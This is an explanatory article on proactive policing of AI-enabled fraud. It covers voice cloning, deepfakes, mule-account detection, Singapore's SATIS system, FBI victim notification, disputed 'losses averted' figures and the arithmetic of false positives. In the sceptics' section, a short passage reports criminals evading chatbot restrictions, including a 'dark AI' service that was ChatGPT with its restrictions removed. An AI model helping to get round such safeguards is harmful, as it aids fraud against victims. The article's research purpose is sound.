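# Proactive policing of AI-enabled crime: detection, prediction and civil liberties

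## AI-enabled crime and the case for proactive policing

AI-enabled crime is crime that offenders use artificial intelligence to commit, scale or hide. Much of it is fraud, such as a phone scam that uses a cloned voice or a fake video in which a celebrity recommends an investment. The term also covers sexual images of children that offenders generate with AI, and some hacking. Few of these offences are new in law, but AI mostly makes them easier to commit and harder for victims to recognise.

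Police usually hear about a fraud from the victim, after the money has gone. In proactive policing, they act on their own search for crime or risk rather than in response to a complaint or emergency call. Police did this before computers, for example by sending patrols to streets with many burglaries. Software now lets police and banks search very large sets of records for offenders, likely victims and criminal accounts. Supporters think slower methods cannot keep up with automated scams. Critics say the tools mark innocent people as suspects and repeat the biases of past policing.

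### What offenders do with AI

Voice-cloning software imitates a particular person's speech from a recording, and callers use it to pose as a son or granddaughter in trouble who needs money at once. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts victims' losses to these "distress" calls at just over $5 million. In Britain, some victims told the City of London Police, the national lead force for fraud, that they believed criminals had cloned voices to get past telephone banking security checks.

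A deepfake is a synthetic video, image or recording of a real person. One victim told the same force about a social media video in which a celebrity seemed to promote an investment. The victim paid in, saw apparent profits on a convincing platform, and only later found warnings that the video was probably AI-generated. Companies fall for deepfakes too. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, an account of a research workshop in March 2025, describes criminals who obtained bank transfers by impersonating people on video, and reports losses of tens of millions of pounds in some AI-enabled cases.

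Phishing, in which criminals pose as a trusted sender to extract passwords or money, depends more on volume than on realism. The *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, describes criminals who combine ready-made phishing kits with large language models, the text-writing programs behind chatbots, to send more and better messages. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) points out that defenders catch mass scams largely by recognising recycled wording, which a language model can avoid by wording every message differently.

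### How much of it there is

Nobody knows how much AI-enabled crime there is, though two official counts exist. In the financial year 2024-25, the City of London Police received 193 reports in which the victim named AI as a factor. In 2025-26 it received 956. Total losses in those reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, and the average loss per report rose from about £6,200 to about £10,000.

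The American figures are much larger. The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893,346,472. These made up 2.2% of all 1,008,597 complaints and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in total losses. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI-related losses. The bureau did not use the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so its figures cannot yet show a trend.

The British figures for AI-enabled fraud are very small compared with those for fraud as a whole. The Home Office estimates that people in England and Wales experienced over 4 million frauds in the year to September 2025, or 45% of all crime in the national crime survey, and that fraud cost at least £14.4 billion in 2023-24. There were more than 4,000 estimated frauds for each of the 956 reports that named AI. This comparison understates AI's share, because the survey includes unreported frauds and the £14.4 billion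 includes social costs as well as stolen money. But no plausible correction would make the AI reports a large share of the total.

Both AI counts depend on what victims notice. Someone who answers a well-written phishing email has no way to tell whether a person or a program wrote it. The investor who trusted the celebrity video learned about the AI only from warnings afterwards, and without them would have reported an ordinary investment fraud. In the FBI's data, investment scams cost Americans over $8 billion in 2025, and complainants mentioned AI in cases worth $632 million. The bureau concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably right, but the gap alone can't prove it, because it would look the same if most investment scammers still worked without AI.

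The counts can also be too high. The FBI applies its "AI Related" label to any complaint that contains a reference to artificial intelligence, so a complaint about a fake "AI trading" platform would qualify even if the fraudsters used no AI. Victims may also suspect that a voice was cloned, but a forensic examination might not confirm it.

The fivefold British rise therefore mixes more use of AI by criminals with more awareness of AI among victims, and no one can yet separate the two. The *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026), from Britain's National Crime Agency, rated the overall threat from fraud as unchanged in 2025 and the harm from it as greater. It judged that AI was making fraud more effective, but did not report a surge in fraud to match the surge in reports that mention AI.

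### Detection, prediction and disruption

People who argue about proactive policing often run together three activities that need different evidence.

Detection means inferring from data that a crime has happened or is under way. A bank's software might flag an account that was opened last week, received payments from thirty strangers and forwarded each payment abroad within minutes. This pattern is typical of a mule account, which criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money, with or without the holder's knowledge. Investigators can check the inference because the payments have already taken place.

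Prediction means estimating from data where a crime will happen, or who will commit or suffer one. An example is a forecast that certain blocks will be burgled next week. Such a forecast is hard to check once police act on it, because if they patrol those blocks heavily and no burglary follows, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrols may have prevented the crime.

Disruption is action that takes away the means of committing crime, such as blocking a scam call centre's phone numbers, whether or not anyone goes to court. Disruption can follow a detection or a prediction, and it can hurt people if either was wrong.

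Many of these tools learn from past cases. A bank that wants to find mule accounts, for example, starts with old accounts that investigators have sorted into mules and ordinary customers. It describes each account by features such as its age, the number of new payers and how long money stays. A training program gives each feature a weight, scores the old accounts and repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the scores closer to the investigators' labels. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the score is 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is a constant plus the weighted sum of the features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training ends with a constant of −6 and adds 2 for an account less than a month old, 1.5 for ten or more new payers and 3 if money leaves within an hour. A new account with all three features has z = 0.5 and a score of 0.62, while an account with none of them scores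 0.002. The bank then chooses a threshold, and the tool flags every account above it. A flag only marks an account for attention. A high score shows that the account resembles those that investigators once labelled as mules. Mules that they never caught are labelled as ordinary customers in the training data, so the model learns to give similar accounts low scores.

### The argument for acting first

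The case for proactive tools starts from the limits of reactive policing. The Home Office estimates that more than two-thirds of frauds against British victims have an international element, which makes many offenders hard to arrest. Its officials write that "enforcement against perpetrators alone will not prevent the widespread harm", and they want to act early against the phone numbers, websites and accounts that fraudsters depend on. Reactive policing is also slow. Until this year the City of London Police took an average of 37 days to review a fraud report, decide which force should have it and update the victim. It has since cut that to five days, which shows that reactive policing can improve, but that is still much longer than a bank transfer can take.

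A scammer with a chatbot can hold many more conversations at once, and police forces can't hire fast enough to keep up. The OSCE, a security organisation of European, North American and Central Asian states, recommends data analysis partly because it helps agencies with limited resources plan proactively. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence boosts potential of organised crime in EU tenfold*, Europol, the European Union's police agency, regards AI as an amplifier of the speed and scope of crime, and its director, Catherine De Bolle, has asked for new laws to give police better access to data. Supporters can also cite Operation Level Up, the FBI's campaign against cryptocurrency investment scams, which the bureau credits with cutting potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. That figure is the bureau's own estimate of money that people would otherwise have lost,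 so outsiders will find it hard to check.

The fullest British version of the argument is *AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025), published in March 2025 by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The report accepts that criminal use of AI is still "at an early stage" but finds widespread evidence of a substantial acceleration, above all in financial crime, child abuse imagery, phishing and romance scams. AI lets criminal groups automate their work and exploit victims' psychological weak points, and the report concludes that the police lack the tools to respond. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* quotes Ardi Janjeva, a co-author of the report, on the need for "combatting AI with AI".

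CETaS's main proposal was an AI Crime Taskforce inside the National Crime Agency's cyber crime unit. It would collect data from every British force on how criminals use AI, work with industry to obstruct them, and quickly expand the use of AI tools to disrupt criminal networks. UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025) adds that the Home Office would fund the taskforce and that it would be a single point of contact. CETaS also proposed a Europol working group on AI-enabled crime and the use of police intelligence to guide the testing of AI models, so that developers could make them less likely to help criminals.

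The research behind this was four months of consultation and interviews with people in government, industry and law enforcement. They see the cases every day, so their alarm deserves some weight, but some of them also work for the bodies that would receive the new money and tools. The taskforce's first task is to log what criminals do with AI, which implies that nobody had been keeping a proper record.

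### The sceptics' evidence

Hughes and colleagues instead studied offenders' own conversations. They took 97,895 threads with AI-related keywords from a Cambridge archive of cybercrime forums, all begun between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They used software to sort the threads by topic and read about 3,200 closely. One researcher also went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

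Hughes and colleagues found much talk about AI but little change in how cybercrime works. Forum members used AI to mass-produce websites for advertising money, run social media bots and help with some romance scams, all of which were already heavily automated. Novices gained little, because ready-made attack scripts already circulate and are easier to use than code from a chatbot. Skilled members saved some time on routine programming. The sellers of one much-publicised "dark AI" service, a chatbot for criminals, admitted that it was just ChatGPT with the restrictions off. The restrictions on mainstream chatbots seemed to work better than their reputation suggests. After 2024, users complained that tricks for evading them lasted a week at most. Hughes and colleagues tell police and policymakers "don't panic", and warn that much of the alarming evidence comes from security companies, which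 have a commercial reason to present a few experiments as a major trend.

How much this counts against CETaS depends on the crime. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, and they say the data offer little direct insight into deepfake and voice fraud against companies and consumers, which they suspect is the work of more professional groups. The police figures concern these same frauds. The forum threads also stop at the end of 2025, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a major innovation could emerge in 2026. They cite the CETaS report as one of a few important early studies, while noting that it relies on what defenders see.

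The one real conflict in the evidence is over whether AI tools make it easier for people with little technical skill to commit crime. The National Crime Agency assesses that they do, but the forum researchers looked for this effect and mostly failed to find it. Both could be right about different offences. A would-be hacker using a chatbot still has to recognise when the code is wrong, whereas a fraudster can buy a voice-cloning service and use it without writing code.

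The sceptical findings weaken the AI-based argument for proactive policing more than they weaken the case for proactive policing itself. Offenders abroad, slow complaints and vanishing money were problems in fraud cases before chatbots, and with over 4 million offences a year they would remain problems if criminals stopped using AI. A tool that finds mule accounts should therefore be judged by its effect on fraud in general. The present figures give little support for new police powers justified specifically by AI.

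### What became of the taskforce

The Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning* reports that the agency first responded by promising to "closely examine" the recommendations. No announcement of a taskforce by that name seems to have followed. The agency is due to merge into a new National Police Service, so the taskforce's proposed home is also changing. The idea of using police knowledge to test AI models has a partial counterpart at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. The institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes staff working with the government's serious crime experts to measure how much models could help criminals.

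The US Justice Department chose to organise its response around prosecution. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*, reported in November that a new Super Intelligence Task Force would lead the department's AI cases.

In Britain, the Home Office committed £31 million to an Online Crime Centre, which it leads with the National Crime Agency. *Home Office and NCA to lead new online crime squad* (Markson, 2026) reported that the centre was to open in April 2026. The centre starts with fraud and high-volume cyber crime, whether or not the offender uses AI. Police and intelligence staff are to work there with staff from banks, telecom firms and technology companies, combining their data to block calls, freeze accounts, take down websites and restrict social media accounts. Officials who piloted the centre expect companies to share data with one another as well as with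 the government, on a scale "not previously seen", according to the National Crime Agency's *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026*.

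## How police detect scams, mule accounts and victims

Pooled data are only useful if investigators can tell which entries belong together. One victim writes a caller's number with the country code, another leaves it out, and a third remembers only the account that received the money. Most police anti-fraud systems collect reports and identifiers, match the entries that refer to the same person or account, link them in a network and score the results, in that order. Someone then decides whether to warn, block, freeze or investigate. Some systems use machine learning for part of this work, and others use none.

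### From a report to a flag

Police start by collecting what victims know. According to the City of London Police's *Privacy information*, people who use Report Fraud, Britain's national reporting service, may give their contact details, an account of the crime, how much they lost and anything they know about the suspect. The force's analysts also receive cases from Cifas, a fraud prevention body, and UK Finance, the banks' trade association. The most valuable details are the identifiers that criminals reuse, such as phone numbers, bank accounts, web addresses, usernames and cryptocurrency wallets.

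Account numbers are easy to match because software can strip out spaces and compare the digits. Names and addresses need a statistical method called record linkage, whose standard form Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. For each field, analysts estimate m, the probability that two records agree if they describe the same person, and u, the probability that they agree if they describe different people. Agreement on a field multiplies the odds of a match by m/u, and disagreement multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u).

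Suppose an analyst compares a suspect in a new report with one record from a file of a million. The odds that both describe the same person start at about one to a million. With invented values, a shared surname multiplies the odds by 90 (0.9/0.01), a shared date of birth by 9,600 (0.96/0.0001) and a different postcode by about 0.2. The odds are now 0.17 to 1, or a 15% chance. A shared phone number with a factor of 70,000 would raise the odds to about 12,000 to 1. The method assumes that the fields are independent, so it can go badly wrong with twins, who share a surname, a birthday and perhaps a family phone.

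The matched records then go into a graph, a network in which nodes stand for reports, people, phones and accounts, and edges stand for relations such as "paid" or "called from". Suppose Asha lost £2,400 to a caller who posed as her bank and told her to move her savings to account P. Ben paid £900 into account Q after a caller said it would release a parcel. Carol hung up on a caller who claimed to be a tax officer, and lost nothing. The graph links their three reports because they all gave the same number for the caller, and that number also connects account P with account Q.

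Investigators now ask the two banks where the money went. P and Q both sent most of it to a third account, R, within an hour. No victim had reported R, because no victim had paid it directly. P also sent £300 to account S, which belongs to the landlord of P's holder.

Account R is new, has more than ten new payers and passes money on within an hour, so the scoring model in the earlier example gives it 0.62. The graph adds a fourth feature, payments from at least two accounts that victims have reported. If training gave this feature a weight of 3, R's score would rise to 0.97. The landlord's account is eight years old, money stays in it and only one reported account has paid it, so its score stays at 0.002. If the model instead added 3 for any payment from a reported account, a single rent payment would raise the landlord's score to 0.047, about nineteen times as high.

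Links can mislead in other ways. Criminals can make a stranger's number appear on a victim's phone, which would wrongly link the stranger to the fraud. Some nodes, such as a bank's real helpline, may also appear in hundreds of unrelated fraud reports. Analysts remove these nodes or give them little weight, because otherwise a program could wrongly attribute all those frauds to one gang.

One National Crime Agency case began with the seizure of a box of British SIM cards on the Thai border, apparently on its way to scam compounds. Investigators compared the cards' serial numbers with suppliers' records, and phone companies used the serial numbers to identify the phone numbers. The companies then shared the phone numbers through Stop Scams UK, an industry group, so that other firms could find online accounts that criminals had opened with those numbers. The agency's description of the case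 includes a lot of matching and linking but mentions no machine learning.

How investigators respond to a flag should depend on how sure they are. Freezing an account should require more certainty than sending a warning, because a mistaken freeze can leave an innocent person without money for rent, whereas a mistaken warning causes a few minutes of worry.

### Scam websites

The best-documented use of machine learning in this field is Singapore's Scam Analytics and Tactical Intervention System (SATIS), which finds and blocks scam websites. HTX, the home affairs ministry's science and technology agency, built it for the police with GovTech, the government's technology agency. It began in 2023 as a faster way for officers to sort and block sites. *Beating hi-tech scams with hi-tech systems* (Lim, 2024) describes the two agencies as still working to add AI tools in September 2024.

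The main AI tool is a classifier called rMSE. GovTech explains that it compares elements such as a site's web address and logo with authentic sources. A page with a bank's logo at an address the bank does not own would look suspicious. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that the system now analyses over 600,000 websites a day and also searches for new scam sites starting from those already blocked. Flagged sites go to the police, Google or both. Google can show a red warning page in the browser, and the police can tell internet providers to block the site within Singapore.

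GovTech's *How it works* (2025) reports that in early 2024 the agency tested a model built by outside researchers on scam sites from Singapore police files. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was about 70%. Its recall, the share of scam sites that it found, was about 10%. At those rates, the model would find 100 of every 1,000 scam sites and wrongly flag about 43 innocent sites. The researchers had trained it mostly on internationally known scam sites, many of which no longer existed. GovTech then trained it further on part of the local police data, and both measures rose above 90%.

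The police data therefore mattered more than how sophisticated the model was. Precision alone is a poor guide to harm, because the number of innocent sites wrongly flagged also depends on how many sites a tool flags. With precision and recall both at exactly 90%, the improved tool would catch 900 of the 1,000 scam sites and wrongly flag 100 innocent ones. That is more than twice as many wrongly flagged sites as with the weaker model, because the improved tool flags far more sites overall. These results come from the developer's own tests, and precision in daily use also depends on how rare scam sites are among the 600,000.

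Singapore's government wants to let a computer program issue blocking directions when it identifies scam content with high confidence. Goh Pei Ming, a senior minister of state for home affairs, presented this change in the law in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (Goh, 2026). Goh said that people would still assess the less certain cases and audit the system. As evidence of accuracy, Goh told parliament that the police had issued over 70,000 website-blocking directions in 2026 and received only six requests to reconsider.

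That number is weak evidence because scammers have little reason to appeal, and the owner of a small foreign shop may never learn that Singapore has blocked its site. A random sample of blocked sites, checked by people who do not know the program's score, would be much stronger evidence. In *Speech by He Ting Ru on Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026), an opposition member of parliament asked for the error rates of automated directions and the time taken to resolve false positives.

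### Mule accounts

A bank sees its own customers' payments but usually not what happens to the money at the next bank. Police receive reports from victims whichever bank they use, but see few payments. To combine this information, the Singapore police are working with HTX to develop the National Scams List, a platform on which police, banks, phone companies and online services exchange details of suspicious accounts. Goh gives the example of a phone number that a phone company has detected in scam calls and that also belongs to the holder of a bank account receiving the proceeds.

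Goh calls the procedure "fanning out". Police order a company to disable an account and share its details with other companies, which search their own records for associated accounts, such as those that have sent it money or received money from it. If an associated account meets conditions set by the police, the company must report it. Officers assess the report and may pass it on, which starts the cycle again. The conditions have to be narrow because, if every account has dealt with 20 others, three rounds without a filter could reach 8,000 accounts, most of them belonging to landlords, employers and friends.

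In a trial, the Singapore Police Force shared account numbers and the holders' details with selected banks. The police say that for every account shared, the banks found and disrupted at least one more that nobody had reported. Goh told parliament that the banks found one additional account on average, which is a weaker claim because most of the discoveries could have come from a few large networks. Both versions are good evidence that sharing finds accounts that complaints miss, but neither the police nor the minister said how many of the new accounts were confirmed as mules.

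The list is mainly a way to exchange and match data, though companies may use machine learning to search their own records. Singapore uses a trained model more directly in Singpass, the national digital identity system that people use to open bank accounts and deal with the government. A second-generation model, introduced in 2026, analyses about three million transactions a day for signs that someone has taken over or sold an identity. Intelligence from Singpass analytics helped uncover a job scam syndicate, with five arrests and 20 accounts under investigation. The central bank is also testing whether models trained on data from several banks can detect scam payments better, but it has not yet announced the results.

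India has gone further towards scoring the accounts themselves. The Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, a subsidiary of the central bank, studied nineteen patterns of mule behaviour with banks and then developed MuleHunter.AI, a machine-learning system that banks run on their own accounts and transactions. The police contribute through the Suspect Registry, which the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre launched in September 2024 to collect identifiers of suspected fraudsters from complaints to the national cybercrime portal. A bank can check its customers against the registry and use the entries as examples to train the model to recognise mule accounts. But an entry records only a suspicion, and if investigators registered an innocent customer by mistake, the model would learn to flag similar customers.

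In Britain, the matching happens in the reporting service Report Fraud. The Record's *As fraud surges, UK prepares to replace its broken reporting service* reported that the service's crime and intelligence system runs on Foundry, a data platform made by the American company Palantir. Police had used the system since November 2024, more than a year before the service's formal public launch. Officers cannot read millions of reports, so the software automatically compares the evidence in them, and analysts at the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau look for patterns and send intelligence packages to investigators. The old service exchanged data in batches. In The Record's *UK launches landmark 'Report Fraud' service to tackle cybercrime and fraud*, a detective superintendent explained that the new one works in real time and produces packages for companies as well as police.

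The public descriptions do not mention a model that scores suspects, and none of this requires one. The police hope to add more sophisticated analytics later. Jonathan Frost, who worked at the bureau for more than a decade, praised the idea of combining complaints but told The Record that the real test would be turning the data into a strategy. The police must rely on phone companies, platforms and banks to block most of what the analysts find.

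The Online Crime Centre should help with that. The Home Office wants it to work closely with Report Fraud and to add data on criminals' behaviour. Its documented results so far are modest. Discussions with companies through the centre led the National Crime Agency to issue an alert about criminals who load stolen card details into phone wallets.

Data Fusion, a related British project that has produced more results, combines staff and data from the agency and eight large banks. Since July 2025 it has sent more than 100 pieces of financial intelligence to law enforcement and more than 50 to banks. It has also led to at least 50 pieces of intelligence work at the agency. The agency plans to add machine learning and large language models as it turns the project into a full service by 2027-28, so the results so far do not depend on them.

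### Victims who have not complained

Police can also use these links to find victims. In Singapore, police and banks look up who has paid into accounts they already connect to scams, then text those people telling them to stop paying. Stomp's *Over $34.2 million in losses prevented after 3,500 scam attempts thwarted* (2026) describes this way of finding victims in an operation at the end of 2025.

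The technology is robotic process automation, software that repeats clerical steps such as copying an account number into a form, retrieving a list of payers and sending each one a message. It follows fixed instructions and does not learn from data. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Anti-Scam Centre of the Singapore Police Force* describes a similar, earlier project in Singapore, in which software extracted phone numbers from images in open sources and automation sent warnings that reached more than 11,000 potential victims in 2022.

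Between 1 May and 30 June 2026, officers and five banks sent over 3,800 messages to more than 3,300 customers. The Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026) reports that the operation disrupted more than 600 scams and averted over S$38 million in losses. That leaves about 2,700 people whose messages did not lead to a recorded disruption. The police give no breakdown, but some had probably stopped paying already, some may have ignored the text, and others may not have been victims. Stomp confused recipients with scams stopped in its headline about the earlier operation, reporting 3,500 "scam attempts thwarted" when 3,500 was the number of people who received a message.

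American investigators do something similar with cryptocurrency. The blockchain, a public ledger of payments, shows which wallet paid which, but not who owns them. In Operation Level Up, which began in January 2024, FBI agents start with wallets that receive the proceeds of fraud and trace the payments backwards. Cryptocurrency exchanges and other companies help identify the payers, and the agents then phone them. FBI officials described the method in *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes* (Ward, 2025). It is graph analysis done by investigators, and nothing in the description depends on machine learning.

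The calls are difficult because many victims see a false account balance showing large profits, and an agent has to disrupt "everything that they believe is true". Scammers also pose as police, so agents offer a way to verify who they are and never ask for money or personal information.

By early 2025 the FBI had told more than 4,300 people that they were being defrauded, and about three-quarters had not known. Orrick (2025), a law firm's summary of a Justice Department report, reports a total of 6,475 by 30 June 2025, with 77% unaware of the fraud. Fox 5 Atlanta's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* puts the total at over 8,000 by the end of that year. In 2025 alone the bureau notified 3,780 people and referred 38 to specialists for suicide intervention.

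The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest-Ever Crackdown on Scammers* (2026), published on 24 November, gives the newest total: the FBI has directly warned over 11,000 Americans and prevented more than $690 million in losses. The department credits these results to Operation Blackout, a wider campaign against scam centres, and does not mention Level Up. But the figures follow so closely from Level Up's earlier totals that the new campaign has probably absorbed Level Up.

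The high share of unaware victims is some of the strongest evidence for proactive detection. People who believe their investment is doing well do not complain to the police, so police who wait for complaints will reach them only after they have lost more. However, the percentages do not measure false positives because they cover only people agents had classified as victims.

Tracing also finds victims much faster than it recovers money. In Operation Atlantic, the National Crime Agency and its American and Canadian partners identified 20,000 victims of a scam that tricks people into granting access to their wallets. They froze a little over $12 million, or about $600 per victim.

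### Deepfake detectors and AI personas

Deepfake detection is a smaller part of this work than its publicity suggests. A detector is usually a classifier trained on real and synthetic recordings to detect traces such as unnatural frequencies in a voice, odd edges around a face or lips that don't match the sound. Compression by messaging apps and phone lines can remove these traces, and generators released after the detector was trained may leave different ones.

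Leading open-source deepfake detectors performed far worse on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark of recordings and images that circulated online in 2024, than on older test sets. A standard measure of their ability to separate real from fake fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. These results are from 2025, and both generators and detectors have changed since.

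In February 2026 the British government announced that it would work with Microsoft and academic experts to develop a framework for testing how well detection tools work against real threats such as fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse. Police need this kind of test before they buy a tool, because one that is accurate on the vendor's own examples may still fail on a compressed clip from a victim's phone.

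Even a perfect detector of AI-generated media would leave police with most of the work of investigating fraud. Victims of a voice-clone call rarely have a recording to test, and a real voice can read out a fraudulent script. To stop the money, investigators still need the phone number and the receiving account. Detectors are more useful for examining a video advertisement that is still online, or for deciding whether an image of abuse shows a real child whom police must find.

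Police or their contractors can use AI personas, which are chatbots posing as people, to deceive suspects. In April 2025, 404 Media and Wired reported on Overwatch, a product from the American company Massive Blue that offered police invented characters to chat with suspects online. Company material included profiles of a "radicalized" protester and of a child, the latter for use against traffickers. Pinal County, Arizona, had paid $360,000 for the service, which had led to no known arrests by the summer of 2024.

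AI personas are probably better suited to fraud than to protest, because scammers approach strangers and soon ask for payment. A bot that poses as a victim can keep them talking until they name a mule account, which a bank can then examine. Apate.ai, an Australian company, runs such bots, and Commonwealth Bank has used the information they gather. But these are commercial projects, and there is little public evidence that police personas have achieved anything comparable. Unlike record matching, personas also take part in the conversation, so they can end up encouraging the conduct they are supposed to detect.

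### What "losses averted" measures

Most claims that warnings to scam victims succeed are based on estimates of how much more the victims would have lost without them. For example, a victim may have already paid S$10,000, intend to pay another S$5,000 and have S$80,000 in savings, in a type of scam where similar victims go on to lose S$20,000 more. The potential loss prevented by a warning could be reported as S$5,000, S$20,000 or S$80,000. The actual saving would be zero if the victim was about to become suspicious anyway.

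The Singapore police do not explain their method in their announcements, but the published figures allow a rough check. The Singapore Police Force's *Joint Operation Between The Anti-Scam Centre And Six Partnering Banks* (2025) and *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 500 Scams* (2025) cover the earlier operations. The last column of the table below shows the losses averted per scam disrupted.

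| Operation | Customers messaged | Scams disrupted | Losses "averted" | Averted per scam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2024 | over 8,700 | over 1,444 | over S$73 million | about S$51,000 |
| September–October 2025 | over 4,000 | over 500 | over S$33 million | about S$66,000 |
| May–June 2026 | over 3,300 | over 600 | over S$38 million | about S$63,000 |

In the first half of 2026, the average reported scam in Singapore cost about S$24,000 and the median only S$1,350. The estimate for May and June implies that each disrupted scam would have cost its victim S$63,000 more than they had already paid. This is possible if the operation mostly reached victims of investment scams and official-impersonation scams, who lose an average of S$75,000 and S$67,000 respectively. But it also covered job, rental and e-commerce scams, and the average e-commerce victim loses about S$2,200. The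 police may also be counting money saved by people outside the 600 cases, but readers cannot check this without the method.

The FBI's estimated savings come to about $66,000 per person notified in early 2025, $62,000 by that June and $63,000 in November 2026. The average may be this stable because the bureau multiplies the number of people by a standard sum, or because victims have similar amounts in savings. About a quarter of those notified already knew that they were victims, and it is unclear how much the call saved them. Even if the estimate is accurate, the $225 million saved in 2025 is about 3% of the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud that year.

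A rise in losses averted is not clearly good news, because the figure partly reflects how much fraud there is to interrupt. The Singapore Police Force reported S$483 million averted in 2024, when SATIS was already running, but scam cases rose by 10.6% that year and losses rose by 70.6% to at least S$1.1 billion. In 2025, losses fell by 18% and the sum averted fell to S$339 million, according to *Advancing the Whole-of-Society Effort to Fight Scams* (Goh, 2026). The sum averted in the first half of 2026 was S$127.1 million.

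Counts of blocked accounts have a similar weakness. They don't show how much the blocking hurt a scam network, which depends on how fast the network could replace the accounts. During a "Disruption Week" in May 2026, American investigators gave technology companies information on scam networks in Southeast Asia. The IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026) reports action against more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts, and a freeze on $3.8 million in cryptocurrency.

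Reported crime is a better measure, and here Singapore has real progress to show. Scam cases fell by 14.4% in the first half of 2026, from 19,644 to 16,821, after a fall of 26% in the same period a year earlier. Supporters of proactive policing can fairly point out that this happened while police blocked 72% more websites. But a great deal else changed at the same time:

- Courts could order caning for scammers and mules from 30 December 2025.
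- Phone companies limited customers to ten postpaid SIM cards from February 2026, and blocked over 70 million potential scam calls in six months.
- Banks delayed or blocked transfers that would drain large accounts, and by the end of June customers had locked away almost S$49 billion of savings.
- Apple, Google and Meta had to act against impersonation under government directives.

A website classifier does not appear to be the main cause of the decline. Cases that began with a phone call fell by 1,575, or 49%, while the total fell by 2,823. "Fake friend" call scams, in which a caller pretends to be someone the victim knows, fell by 699. Phishing, where fake websites matter most, fell by 668. E-commerce scams rose by 625, which may mean that some offenders changed their methods instead of giving up. SATIS may well have helped to reduce phishing, but call blocking and SIM limits are at least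 as plausible an explanation for much of the overall fall. The police attribute the improvement to multiple factors.

Plain automation may also deserve more of the credit than machine learning. The text-message operations, in which a program looks up payers and texts them, accounted for S$99.5 million in losses averted during those six months. That would be 78% of the S$127.1 million if the police include the operations in that total. The estimate has all the problems described above, but it is the police's own.

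A fair test of warnings would compare people who have received one with similar people who are still waiting for one. Police should not withhold warnings from known victims for an experiment, but they cannot reach everyone on the same day. When there is a backlog, they could warn people in random order and compare how much each group pays scammers before the later group is warned. Banks already hold the payment records, so the comparison would need no new data.

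## False positives and frozen bank accounts

Police and banks use flags to send warnings and to block people's access to their own money. Because mule accounts are rare, even a tool that rarely flags innocent customers can flag more of them than criminals.

### Why an accurate tool can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a country has 10 million bank accounts and 10,000 of them are mules. The base rate, the share of all accounts that are mules, is then 0.1%. Suppose also that a tool catches 90% of the mules and flags only 1% of the 9,990,000 innocent accounts. It would flag 9,000 mules and 99,900 innocent accounts, so only about 8% of its 108,900 flags would be correct.

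The general formula is

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

where b is the base rate, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate, the share of innocent accounts that the tool flags. It is easy to confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. In this example the false positive rate is 1%, but 92% of the flags are wrong.

If engineers cut the false positive rate to 0.1% and the tool still catches 90% of the mules, false flags fall to 9,990 and precision rises to about 47%, so slightly more than half of the flagged customers are still innocent. To reach 90% precision, the tool could wrongly flag only one in every 10,000 innocent accounts.

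Overall accuracy hides this problem. The tool with 8% precision classifies 99% of all accounts correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would be correct for 99.9%. Tests on artificial samples hide it too. If a vendor tests the same tool on 1,000 mules and 1,000 innocent customers, the tool will flag 900 mules and 10 innocent customers, a precision of 99%.

In practice nobody knows the base rate, because nobody has a complete list of mules. With 50,000 mules among the 10 million accounts, the original tool's precision would be 31% instead of 8%. A single figure for the whole population can also hide higher error rates for some groups of customers.

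### Choosing a threshold

A bank can reduce false flags by raising the tool's threshold, but it will then miss more mules. The table shows this trade-off with invented figures for the same 10 million accounts.

| Threshold | Mules caught | Mules missed | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 1,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| Medium | 7,000 | 3,000 | 9,990 | 41% |
| High | 4,000 | 6,000 | 999 | 80% |

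The right threshold depends on what the bank does to flagged accounts. Let p be the probability that a flagged account is a mule account, B the benefit of acting against a real mule, and C the harm of acting against an innocent customer. Acting does more good than harm on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently if p is greater than C/(B + C).

Suppose that freezing a mule account saves later victims $1,000, and that a mistaken freeze costs an innocent customer $500 in late fees and lost business. The bank should freeze an account only if the chance that it is a mule account is above 33%. A phone call about a strange payment might save only $100, because a real mule can lie, but it costs an innocent customer perhaps $5 worth of time. The call is worth making if that chance is above 5%. With the low threshold for flagging accounts, the bank could justify calling the holders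 of flagged accounts but not freezing their money.

This calculation lets savings for some people offset harm to others. Many people would object to freezing 9,990 innocent customers' accounts to stop 7,000 mules, even if the savings exceeded the harm, and especially if nobody compensated the customers.

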